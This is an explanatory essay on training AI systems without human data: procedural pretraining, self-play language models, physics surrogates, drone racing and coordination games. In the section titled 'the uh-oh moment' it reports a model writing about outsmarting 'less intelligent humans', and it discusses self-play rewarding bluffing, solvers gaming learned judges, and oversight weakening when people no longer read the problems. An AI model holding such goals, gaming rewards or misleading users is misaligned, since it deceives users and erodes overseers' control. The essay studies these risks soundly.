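*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision network only on abstract patterns of colour and texture drawn by short programs. The network turns any picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. To classify a photograph, the system searches a separate database of labelled photographs for the nearest matches and takes the most common label among them. It correctly identified 75% of flowers in one test, compared with 60% for a network trained on real photographs of places. On ImageNet it reached 38%, compared with 47% for the network trained on places and 69% for one trained on ImageNet.

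The system mistakenly gives the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel very different lists, because nothing in its training showed that they belong to one object. In return, the developers know exactly where its knowledge of real things is stored. If they delete a photograph from the database, nothing of it remains in the weights.

### General structure and particular facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain results like these by dividing what a model learns into two parts. *Universal structure* includes patterns that appear in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and copying. *Contingent information* covers the facts of a particular world, such as the spelling of "bicycle" or the capital of France. They write a model's error as

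L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information in its training data and D_u the amount of universal structure. Web text increases both kinds. Generated programs increase only D_u, so the term with D_c stays large however long training continues. The formula is an interpretation that fits the curves, and the researchers haven't measured the two amounts separately. If it is right, though, part of what language models gain from reading more text has nothing to do with what the text is about.

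Models can learn demanding skills from randomly generated data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute random, meaningless programs step by step. It could then run human-written programs it had never seen, including ones that multiply binary numbers and solve logic problems.

For a system meant to know nothing about people, pretraining on random computation is the method with the least human input so far. Even AlphaGeometry, which also started from random weights, used geometric constructions that people had chosen. Bloem claims that a model pretrained on random computation is guaranteed to contain no sensitive data and no social biases learned from data. This claim is convincing for the weights, as long as nobody trains the model further on real data.

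A model pretrained only on program outputs and formal languages learns no facts about the world, including chemistry, the properties of materials and physical constants, and more computation won't supply them. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows why a general predictor is a poor substitute for these facts. If a predictor only approximates the ideal universal one, its extra error in a world that takes K bits to describe can grow in proportion to 2^K, a factor of about a thousand for a 10-bit world and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one. This worst case arises in infinitely many possible worlds. A given model may do much better in ours, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. A developer who wants an engineering system would have to add the facts, but could include tables of material strengths and leave out anything people wrote about each other.

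The ignorance of people also applies only to the weights, because a model that learns from examples in its input can learn about people from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network never trained on a face, but it matched faces by appearance and expression when given a database of celebrity photographs. Kong and Das list predicting which customers will leave and identifying fraud among the uses of models like TabFM. Such a model has seen no real person's data in training, but it can predict what a company's customers will do from that company's records. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model covers any learnt representation of what people do, so it includes what the model learns from the records, even if that lasts only while the table is in the input.

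Developers would therefore have to control what information the system receives in use as well as in training. That is feasible for a program that designs bridges from a specification. It is harder if people have to oversee the system because, as Shah pointed out, it would learn about them in the process.

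## Letting a language model set its own problems

Cowsik and colleagues' generator and learner both started from random weights. Most "zero data" methods instead have a pretrained language model set its own problems, as in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero. Zhao and colleagues argue that experts can't keep writing good problems fast enough, and that a system that surpasses people may learn little from problems they write. *LongZero* (October 2026) lists versions of the idea for games, agents and reasoning about long documents.

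### The Absolute Zero loop

The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses one language model in two roles, as proposer and as solver. Its problems concern short Python programs, such as this one:

```
def f(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)
```

The program adds up the even numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives the output 6. A program, an input and an output can make three types of task:

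- Deduction: the solver gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output, 6.
- Abduction: the solver gets the program and the output 6, and has to find an input that produces it. The answer [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3, 4], because Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- Induction: the solver gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests it on other inputs, so a program that merely memorises the examples fails.

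Each round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a banned package (one of them can delete files) or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer.
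3. The solver attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Both roles receive rewards, which together adjust the weights they share.

The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged, though they note that the model could have started without it.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of several attempts at the task that succeed:

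r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The reward is 0.5 if four succeed, and zero if all eight succeed or none do. As with the theorem prover STP, the proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver can only just manage.

### What the loop gained

The scores below are the average of a coding score and a mathematics score, on tests that people wrote.

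| Starting model | Before | After self-set problems | Best result from the same start with human-curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 general, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

In Zhao and colleagues' main result, their 7-billion-weight coding model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. But the second model started from a general-purpose Qwen model and trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. From that same start, the Absolute Zero Reasoner reached only 46.8. Human-curated problems also gave better results with Llama. Self-set problems gave clearly better results only when training started from the coding model, as one would expect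 of a method that practises on code.

The general 7-billion-weight model improved more in mathematics (10.9 points) than in coding (3.2 points), although it had practised only on programs.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and retrained that model. The full method added 7.0 points. The gain fell to 3.5 with only deduction tasks, and to 4.0 when the proposer no longer saw its past tasks. Training only the solver, while the proposer followed a prompt, still added 5.6 points, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on learning to pose better problems.

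### Other ways to check an answer

Python can't check the answer to a word problem, so *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) use a majority vote. The solver answers the same question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the usual justification that the most common of several answers tends to be right more often than a single answer.

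Chen and colleagues give the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and reward it when some but not all of the solver's four answers agree. R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and pays the Challenger

r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

where p is the share of ten answers that match the most common one. Five matching answers earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn 0. A further penalty discourages questions with similar wording.

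A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the problem was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104, about 3.69, down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the other attempts also drop the fraction, the vote rewards 235 instead of the correct answer. The model then makes the same mistake more often in the next round, which strengthens the vote for it.

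Huang and colleagues measured this decay by asking GPT-4o, a stronger model, to answer samples of 200 questions. The voted answers were right 79% of the time after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. Part of the cause is that R-Zero keeps only questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. It keeps these because they are hard enough to be useful, but votes are also least reliable on them. Test scores peaked and then fell at every model size. A model with 0.6 billion weights did best after one round, while one with 4 billion peaked after three and dropped sharply in the fourth.

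A game's rules determine the result, so no voting is needed. *SPIRAL*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), has a language model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game, with the result as the only reward. The researchers subtract the average result for each role in each game because, for example, going first in noughts and crosses is an advantage, so a win from that side deserves less credit. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps. SPIRAL averaged 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 39.7% for training on 25,000 recorded games between copies of a larger language model.

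Some tasks, such as following instructions, have no rules for checking answers, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judging model's score as the reward. Such judges usually learn from people's ratings. Zhao and colleagues add that learned judges are easy to exploit, since a solver can find answers that score well without being good. Kuba and colleagues first reported that their method worked better than training on existing data, but in the abstract of the conference version they say only that self-play alone can improve the model effectively.

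The strictest checker is formal verification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) have the proposer write a specification, a mathematical description of what a program must do. The solver writes the program with a proof, and the tool Verus accepts it only if it meets the specification for every possible input. Verus can reject a correct program when it can't verify the proof, so the researchers train on accepted programs and don't penalise rejected ones. A specification can also be too weak. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that requires only a sorted list.

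| Method | Checker | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Linear equations: 44% to 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3, 4 billion | Mathematics tests: 42.6 to 49.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules of a game | Qwen3, 4 billion | Eight reasoning tests: 34.0% to 44.5% |
| Wilf and colleagues | Formal verification | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | Verified programs: 25% on a new test set, against 11% after training on the seed problems alone |

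The tests differ, so the checkers can't be ranked by the size of these gains. Huang and colleagues compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero directly, and R-Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher in mathematics on four starting models. But R-Zero had trained on mathematics, while Absolute Zero had trained on code.

When Wilf and colleagues trained on every solution, whether or not the checker had verified it, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell by about half on all three of their test sets. Removing the difficulty labels from example problems had a much smaller effect, lowering the average score by about 6%.

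### Plateaus and collapse

A checker selects the problems fit to practise on and marks the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two jobs, using a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that learned to predict the output of Python programs it had written. Some runs used a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, while others had no filter. The model started at about 14% accuracy.

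| Filter on problems | How the solver's answers were marked | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Against Python's output | 71% |
| On | By agreement among 16 answers | 67% |
| Off | Against Python's output | Below 1% |
| Off | By agreement among 16 answers | Below 1% |

Without the filter, the proposer increasingly wrote programs with unpredictable outputs, such as ones that depend on the order in which Python stores a set. Grading the solver against the true output then taught it nothing useful. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its answers were almost perfectly consistent but almost always wrong.

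Surprisingly, marking by agreement did nearly as well as marking by Python when the filter was on. This suggests that Python's rejection of bad problems contributes more to Absolute Zero's performance than one might guess from its reward formulas. It may also help explain R-Zero's decline, since R-Zero has no outside check on whether a question makes sense.

When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the invalid programs, accuracy on new problems barely changed, but on the training problems the gap between agreement and correctness rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When they let through 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%, but an average over a mixture of tests was still slightly above its starting level and so didn't reveal the drop.

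Even with the strict filter, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then slowly by replaying old problems, and stalled after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems qualified for training. Letting in some invalid programs to widen the pool made things worse. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside, which would relieve the plateau but weaken the claim that the method needs no data.

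Other researchers blame a loss of variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer's questions stop changing early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. It attributes this to ordinary language having no equivalent of a game's rules, which constrain both players throughout. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "Diversity Illusion", in which questions seem varied but aren't. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording doesn't prevent this. A question about trains can return as a question about boats, and a question from an earlier round can return unchanged, because the penalty compares only questions in the same batch. *R-Diverse* therefore keeps a memory of past questions and compares questions by the skills they require.

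The review *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) predicts that, in domains without a checker, the proposer will favour tidy, familiar tasks close to its pretraining text and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Long conversations between copies of a model also drift towards the same few end states whatever the topic, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The guide in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* eased a similar problem for theorem provers.

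### Does self-play add ability or draw it out?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on what a model learned from "trillions of tokens of text". For coding, their prompt asks for problems similar to the easy ones on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A model can follow that instruction only because it has read LeetCode problems, or a good deal of writing about them. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts by hand.

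"Zero" describes only the final stage, so the important question is whether the model learns anything new in that stage or only gets better at using what it learned in pretraining.

Several results point to better use:

- Chen and colleagues ran a version that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44% to 55%, which is about 70% of the gain from the full method. On multiplication, the format reward produced only about a fifth of the gain. All of these figures are the best test score reached during training, so they are somewhat flattering.
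- Noughts and crosses contains no algebra, yet SPIRAL's model improved at mathematics by playing it and two other simple games. Liu and colleagues found habits such as working through cases one by one in both the games and the mathematics. The model had very likely met this habit in human text, and the games gave it a reason to use it.
- Qwen's developers publish a version of the general 7-billion-weight model that they have tuned to follow instructions. It scores 46.7 on Zhao and colleagues' tests, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner, from the same pretrained model, scores 46.8.
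- Huang and colleagues list random and even negative rewards among the signals that other researchers have used to improve reasoning. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from something the model already had. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 explanation, by Lecheng Yan and colleagues, that corrupted rewards can trigger shortcuts to memorised answers.

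Pu and colleagues also ran their experiment in an invented language with 15 operations, which couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 53% to between 60% and 63%, a much smaller gain than in Python. The comparison is rough, because the model's starting accuracy was far higher in the invented language and the tests were different.

The best evidence that self-play can add something comes from formal verification. Wilf and colleagues' model practised on the test problems, without solutions, and on new problems it wrote. On the largest test set, writing new problems raised its success rate on a single attempt from 34% to 66%. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose less, from 63% to 80%, so much of the gain came from reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. On a second set, though, the ten-attempt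 figure rose from 23% to 54%. Writing and learning from 1,000 new problems in five batches instead of one raised the success rate on the first set from 21% to 42%.

The line between adding new abilities and drawing out existing ones isn't sharp. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a system sometimes does, and AlphaZero built superhuman chess out of random moves that way. Language-model self-play could in principle compound similarly, but in these experiments it mostly levels off within a few hundred steps. Longer runs with strict checkers might achieve more, but most of the gains so far look like better use of what the model learned in pretraining. *Agent0*, which presents a later system that lets the model use tools, also describes earlier methods as typically limited by the model's inherent capabilities. A decisive test would take problems that the original model never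 solves in many thousands of attempts and count how many it solves after self-play.

### The "uh-oh moment"

While training on its own problems, the Llama model with 8 billion weights wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They saw several such concerning passages and recommend continued human oversight.

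The passage is weak evidence that the model had a dangerous goal. The proposer is rewarded for writing problems that the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting someone fits its role, and nothing suggests that the model acted on it. The passage is much better evidence of what the model knew. A Python interpreter returns outputs and error messages, which could not teach a system that humans exist or that they might be less intelligent than machines. Those ideas came from pretraining and remained after the final stage of training, so a method like this, which starts from a pretrained model, can't produce a system ignorant of people.

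The method may also make oversight harder, because people no longer choose or read the problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard to keep the model's questions reasonable or safe. Absolute Zero's list of banned packages protects the computer that runs the programs but doesn't restrict the ideas in them.

A further concern is that SPIRAL could make a language model more willing to mislead its users, because it rewards the model for winning at poker and negotiation. The poker and Stratego programs also learned to bluff, but they had none of the knowledge about people that a language model gets from its training text. Liu and colleagues tested the model on reasoning problems and other games, which don't measure whether it became more willing to mislead users.

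## Learning from simulators of the physical world

Simulators of the physical world can supply facts about chemistry and materials that random programs can't. They don't need human text, because they use equations to calculate what atoms, fluids or machines will do.

Many of these simulations are slow, so researchers train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation. Suppose an engineer wants to know how heat spreads through 100,000 designs for a metal part, and each simulation takes an hour. She could simulate 5,000 designs, train a network to predict the results from the designs, and use it to estimate the results for the other 95,000 in minutes.

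### Surrogates for atoms

The energy of a group of atoms depends on its electrons. An exact quantum calculation has to treat the positions of all the electrons together, which soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, the concentration of electrons at each point. A DFT program guesses a density, calculates the forces it would exert on the electrons, works out the density those forces would produce, and repeats this until the density stops changing. The final density gives the energy, and the way the energy changes when an atom moves gives the force on that atom. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, which comes from how electrons avoid each other. Physicists approximate this part with formulas called functionals, which give different answers.

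The computing time for density functional theory (DFT) grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. Meta has already run many DFT calculations and published them in two datasets. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes 118 million calculations on crystals. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms. OMol25 took 6.6 billion processor core-hours, or about 47 per calculation, and Meta ran nearly all of it on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

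Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of surrogates for DFT on these datasets and three others, about 500 million structures in total. They estimated that pretraining would take about 10²² arithmetic operations. The network gives each atom a list of numbers that at first depends only on its element. Each layer updates every atom's list using the lists of its neighbours within 6 ångströms (0.6 billionths of a metre). The last layer turns the lists into one energy, from which the program calculates the forces. Meta used different functionals for crystals and molecules, so the network also receives a label for the dataset whose DFT settings it should reproduce.

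UMA cuts the time for one calculation from hours to less than a second, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. This speed matters most in molecular dynamics, where a program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves each one slightly and repeats this up to millions of times. The smallest UMA model runs 16 steps per second for 1,000 atoms, so a million steps take about 17 hours.

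The table compares the medium-sized model with DFT on structures it did not train on, most of them deliberately unlike its training data. Errors are in meV (thousandths of an electronvolt, a unit of energy). The target is Wood and colleagues' rough guide to the accuracy needed for practical use.

| Test | Average error | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, per atom | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Molecular crystals, per atom | 0.84 | 1–3 |
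| Molecules attaching to unfamiliar catalysts | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecules with new chemical formulas | 59.9 | 43 |
| Metal-containing pieces of protein | 55.0 | 43 |
| Gas attaching to unfamiliar porous materials | 294.1 | 100 |

The model meets the target in three tests, narrowly misses it in two, and is far off for the porous materials, which matter for capturing carbon dioxide from air. The 6-ångström limit also causes errors. If a molecule starts 7 ångströms from a catalyst's surface, the model treats the two as having no effect on each other.

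### An error budget

The table measures only how well the surrogate copies DFT. If y is the measured value of some quantity, s the simulation's value and f the surrogate's, then the surrogate's real error has two parts:

f − y = (f − s) + (s − y)

Barroso-Luque and colleagues give figures for both the surrogate's error and the simulation's error in the energy of forming a crystal from its elements. The best surrogates come within about 20 meV per atom of density functional theory (DFT), and DFT comes within 55 meV per atom of experiment on average. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to about √(20² + 55²) = 59 meV. A perfect surrogate would reduce this only to 55 meV, while halving DFT's error would reduce it to 34 meV. These estimates are rough because the two figures come from different sets of compounds.

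Training on simulations can't reduce the second part, because the network never receives y. Training minimises (f − s)², which is smallest when f reproduces s exactly, including the errors in s. Another hundred million simulations would bring the surrogate closer to DFT but would not make DFT more accurate.

Measurements can correct the simulation's errors, and the 55 meV figure already includes such corrections. OMat24 uses a functional called PBE, which typically misses measured formation energies by 50–200 meV per atom, according to *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026). Barroso-Luque and colleagues therefore fitted a few dozen corrections to measurements of 222 compounds. The correction for oxides is 657 meV per oxygen atom. In a crystal where half the atoms are oxygen, it changes the energy by about 330 meV per atom, more than 16 times the surrogate's own error. But the 55 meV figure comes from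 the same 222 compounds used for fitting, so the error on new compounds is probably larger.

Another remedy is to train on a more accurate simulation. *Matlantis-PFP v8* argues that matching PBE more closely may not bring predictions closer to experiment, and describes a surrogate trained with a newer functional, r2SCAN. Levine and colleagues chose one of the most accurate functionals their computing budget allowed for OMol25, so that the dataset would stay useful for longer. Barroso-Luque and colleagues suggest pretraining on a large amount of data that takes little compute to generate, then fine-tuning on a smaller amount from a more accurate method.

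The combined error can be large when surrogates are tested directly against experiment. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani et al., 2025) compared surrogates with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. UMA's density predictions were off by 5.3% on average, while practical work needs errors of no more than 2–3%. In a separate test on 100 minerals, its predictions of Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, were off by 79%. Stiffness depends on how forces change as atoms move, which the surrogates don't train on directly. Another model, ORB, completed every simulation but had errors above 80% on all the stiffness measurements. Two older models failed on more than 85% of the minerals. Low errors at the start of a simulation did not predict whether it would stay stable.

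Surrogates trained mostly on crystals with atoms near their resting positions also underestimate the forces in distorted crystals, a fault that researchers call softening. For OMat24, Barroso-Luque and colleagues therefore added crystals with randomly displaced atoms and simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin. This largely removed the softening, though fine-tuning on the older data brought some of it back.

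### When a surrogate beats its simulator

*Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) shows that a surrogate network trained only on a coarse simulation can be more accurate than the simulation itself.

A simple surrogate can be more accurate than the simulation it learns from because it may be unable to copy all of the simulation's mistakes. Suppose a wave eight grid points long should move half a grid point per step without changing height. One of the coarse methods analysed smears the wave, which keeps only 83% of its height after one step. A surrogate with two weights can copy this result exactly. For a wave four grid points long, the coarse method's error after one step is 52% of the wave's height, but the surrogate's is 39%, because its formula is too simple to reproduce the coarse method's behaviour at every wavelength.

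Koehler and Thuerey prove for three basic equations that a surrogate can be more accurate than the coarse simulation it was trained on, and they find the same effect in experiments with larger networks on two types of flow. They don't claim that it happens in general. It depends on the equation, the network and the kind of error in the simulation, so a developer can't count on it without a more accurate simulation or a measurement to check against. If the only check is the coarse simulation, the surrogate's improvements will count as errors.

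### Fluids and drift

Fluid simulations usually divide space into a grid and calculate how each point changes from one moment to the next. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) collects 15 terabytes of such simulations in 16 datasets, including sound in a maze, convection, exploding stars and the aftermath of colliding neutron stars. Polymathic AI, the research group behind *The Well*, has since trained a single model, Walrus, on many kinds of simulation.

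Ohana and colleagues trained four standard network designs on each dataset for up to 12 hours on one graphics chip. Each network learned to predict the next snapshot from the previous four. To forecast further ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input. The table shows the errors of one design, a modern convolutional network. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 is the error from predicting the average value everywhere.

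| Simulation | One step ahead | Steps 6–12 | Steps 13–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water on a rotating planet | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Sound in a maze | 0.015 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Swimming particles in a thick fluid | 0.047 | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| Convection between a hot and a cold surface | 0.224 | Above 10 | Above 10 |

The first three networks are accurate one step ahead, but by steps 13–30 two of them do worse than predicting the average. Small errors compound because each prediction is the input to the next. An error that grows by 20% per step is about 237 times as large after 30 steps. The networks also trained only on clean snapshots from the simulator, so their training never included inputs containing their own errors.

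The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the long forecasts always start at the beginning of a simulation, while the one-step tests can start anywhere. Ohana and colleagues also chose a modest training budget to show what a scientist might get from ordinary tools, not the best possible result. Another of their designs stayed accurate throughout its forecasts of sound scattering from a staircase-shaped surface, with an error of only 0.003 in the last period. So drift is not inevitable, but a low one-step error is poor evidence that a long forecast will be accurate.

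### How much time surrogates save

Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate, but many published speed-ups are misleading. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their model with a weak baseline.

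McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for comparing neural networks fairly with numerical simulations. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a simulation on a fine grid takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1%, while a network takes one second and has an error of 5%. The network is 100 times faster but less accurate, and on a coarser grid the same simulation might reach 5% error in half a second, faster than the network. The second rule is to compare the network with an efficient numerical method for the equation, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower.

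McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers using stronger numerical methods, which beat the learned ones in seven cases. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains from machine learning. Only four of the 82 papers in their review reported that machine learning did worse, which suggests that many researchers don't publish their failures.

Even a fair comparison of running times leaves out the computation needed to make the surrogate. If each training example requires one simulation, a surrogate trained on 1,000 examples can't save any computation until someone has used it more than 1,000 times, and training the network raises that number further. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a surrogate for fluid seeping through porous material broke even only after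 more than 30,000 uses for errors below 1%. They also reexamined the main demonstration in an influential 2020 paper on learned solvers, where a 440-fold speed-up for each use fell to about 1.5-fold once they included the computation used to make the surrogate.

Researchers now have clearer standards and better shared tests, but there's little evidence that their practices have improved much. Huang, Wang and colleagues find that claims about speed and generalisation still have the weakest support of those they graded, although two of their three detailed case studies are of older, foundational papers. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still lists weak baselines as a cause of inflated claims and calls for campaigns to make researchers aware of the problem. A new count of recent papers using McGreivy and Hakim's rules would show whether practices have improved.

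The case for surrogate models is stronger in atomic simulation, because people use them so often there. OMol25 contains 140 million DFT calculations. A molecular dynamics run of a million steps needs a million force calculations, so about 140 such runs would use as many calculations as the dataset contains. This estimate ignores the computation needed for training and assumes that the runs would otherwise have used DFT, though in practice few people have the computing resources for that. Laboratories around the world can also share the trained model.

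### Racing drones

Robots can practise in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but simulation differs from reality. A simulated drone may have slightly stronger motors than the real one, or a camera that never blurs. At a racing speed of 100 kilometres per hour, an unexpected delay of a fiftieth of a second puts a drone more than half a metre from where it should be, and a racing gate may be only 1.5 metres wide. A system that exploits the simulator's errors, as the hide-and-seek agents did, will do even worse in reality.

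Domain randomisation deals with this gap by training the network in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each practice flight, the program picks new values for properties such as the drone's weight, motor strength, air resistance and control delay. Because the network is rewarded across all of these variations, it can't rely on any exact value. A real drone whose properties fall within the training ranges is just another variation. But the network has to fly more cautiously, since one that must cope with weak motors can't plan turns that only strong ones could manage. A wider range therefore makes the network safer on an unfamiliar drone but usually slower.

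The alternative is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a drone-racing system that learned by trial and error in simulation. The team used real flights to estimate how the drone's sensing and movement differed from the simulation, then added those differences to the simulator (Kaufmann, 2024, *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). According to elektroniknet, the drone flew these flights itself, guided by a precise external positioning system. The real-world data therefore recorded the machine's behaviour rather than a human pilot's.

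Swift then raced three human champions on identical drones, using only its own camera and motion sensor, and won races against all three. The humans had a week to practise on the track, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

Later systems do without the external positioning system. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that matches professional pilots without using precise position data to tune its control or its estimates of where it is. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a system from Delft University of Technology that beat human pilots in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, on a course of 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. The rules banned external positioning, so teams could fine-tune their systems only with data from the drone's own sensors.

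The drone-racing system MonoRace uses a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. Its small control network, trained by reinforcement learning, sends commands directly to the motors 500 times per second (张, 2026, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*). It reached 100 kilometres per hour and beat three former world champions, on a drone and track that the organisers supplied.

This is stronger evidence than Swift's win that a simulator-trained controller can cope with conditions its designers didn't control. But both systems raced on a known course. When four AI drones flew at once, MonoRace finished third because it had no way of avoiding collisions. Other racers are harder to simulate than air resistance, and the problem is worse for driving simulators, which have to model people.

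### What people still choose

People decide what the simulator computes when it produces training data, and their choice of equations matters most. OMat24 uses the PBE functional, with a correction for oxides and fluorides of eight metals, including iron and cobalt. It also starts every calculation with the atoms' magnetic moments aligned. Some materials have lower energy in another magnetic arrangement, which the calculation may never reach, so surrogates trained on OMat24 usually predict the energy of the aligned state even for those materials.

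People also choose the materials. The crystals in OMat24 began as entries in a public database of known and hypothetical materials. OMol25 includes drug-like molecules placed in the pockets of real proteins, and possible battery ingredients assembled from 77 molecular cores and 240 chemical groups that researchers selected. Mannan and colleagues found that surrogates' errors depend on how well the training data represents each kind of material, so these choices affect where a surrogate can be trusted.

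For fluids, the designers set the starting state and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges, such as whether a wall reflects or absorbs sound. The shallow-water simulations in The Well start from records of real weather and use the Earth's terrain. For racing drones, people choose the track, the reward and the range of simulated conditions.

These choices contain some information about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out for abstract puzzles. A dataset full of drug molecules and battery ingredients is evidence of what chemists want to make. But it contains almost nothing about what people believe or how to influence them, so surrogates fit the safety motive better than most systems with practical uses. A model trained without information about people can still be dangerous. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse UMA, and a model that predicts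 how molecules behave could help someone design harmful molecules.

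## Testing self-trained agents with human partners

The game programs described so far faced people only as opponents, and most of the simulator-trained systems don't deal with people at all. But many useful tasks, such as sharing a road junction with other drivers, require cooperation. Self-play can produce a system that cooperates almost perfectly with copies of itself but fails with everyone else.

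### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. The nine 1-point levers are identical, so none of them is the obvious choice.

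In self-play, a program soon settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, say the fourth, because its copy is choosing it too, and it then earns 1 point every time. A program trained separately may settle on any of the nine, so the two match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 points on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play doesn't settle on it because a program and its copy can earn more by matching on one of the others.

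Choosing the fourth lever is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both players share it. The minimax guarantee doesn't apply here, because it holds only when the two players' interests are opposed, and in the lever game both receive the same payoff. "Both choose the fourth lever" is an equilibrium, but this ensures only that a change by the partner can't raise the payoff, and such a change can lower it. The most a player can guarantee against every possible partner is about 0.099 points, by choosing a lever almost uniformly at random.

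Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes whom the program practises with. If J is the average score of two strategies and φ is a random relabelling of the parts of the game that are interchangeable, the program looks for the strategy π that maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

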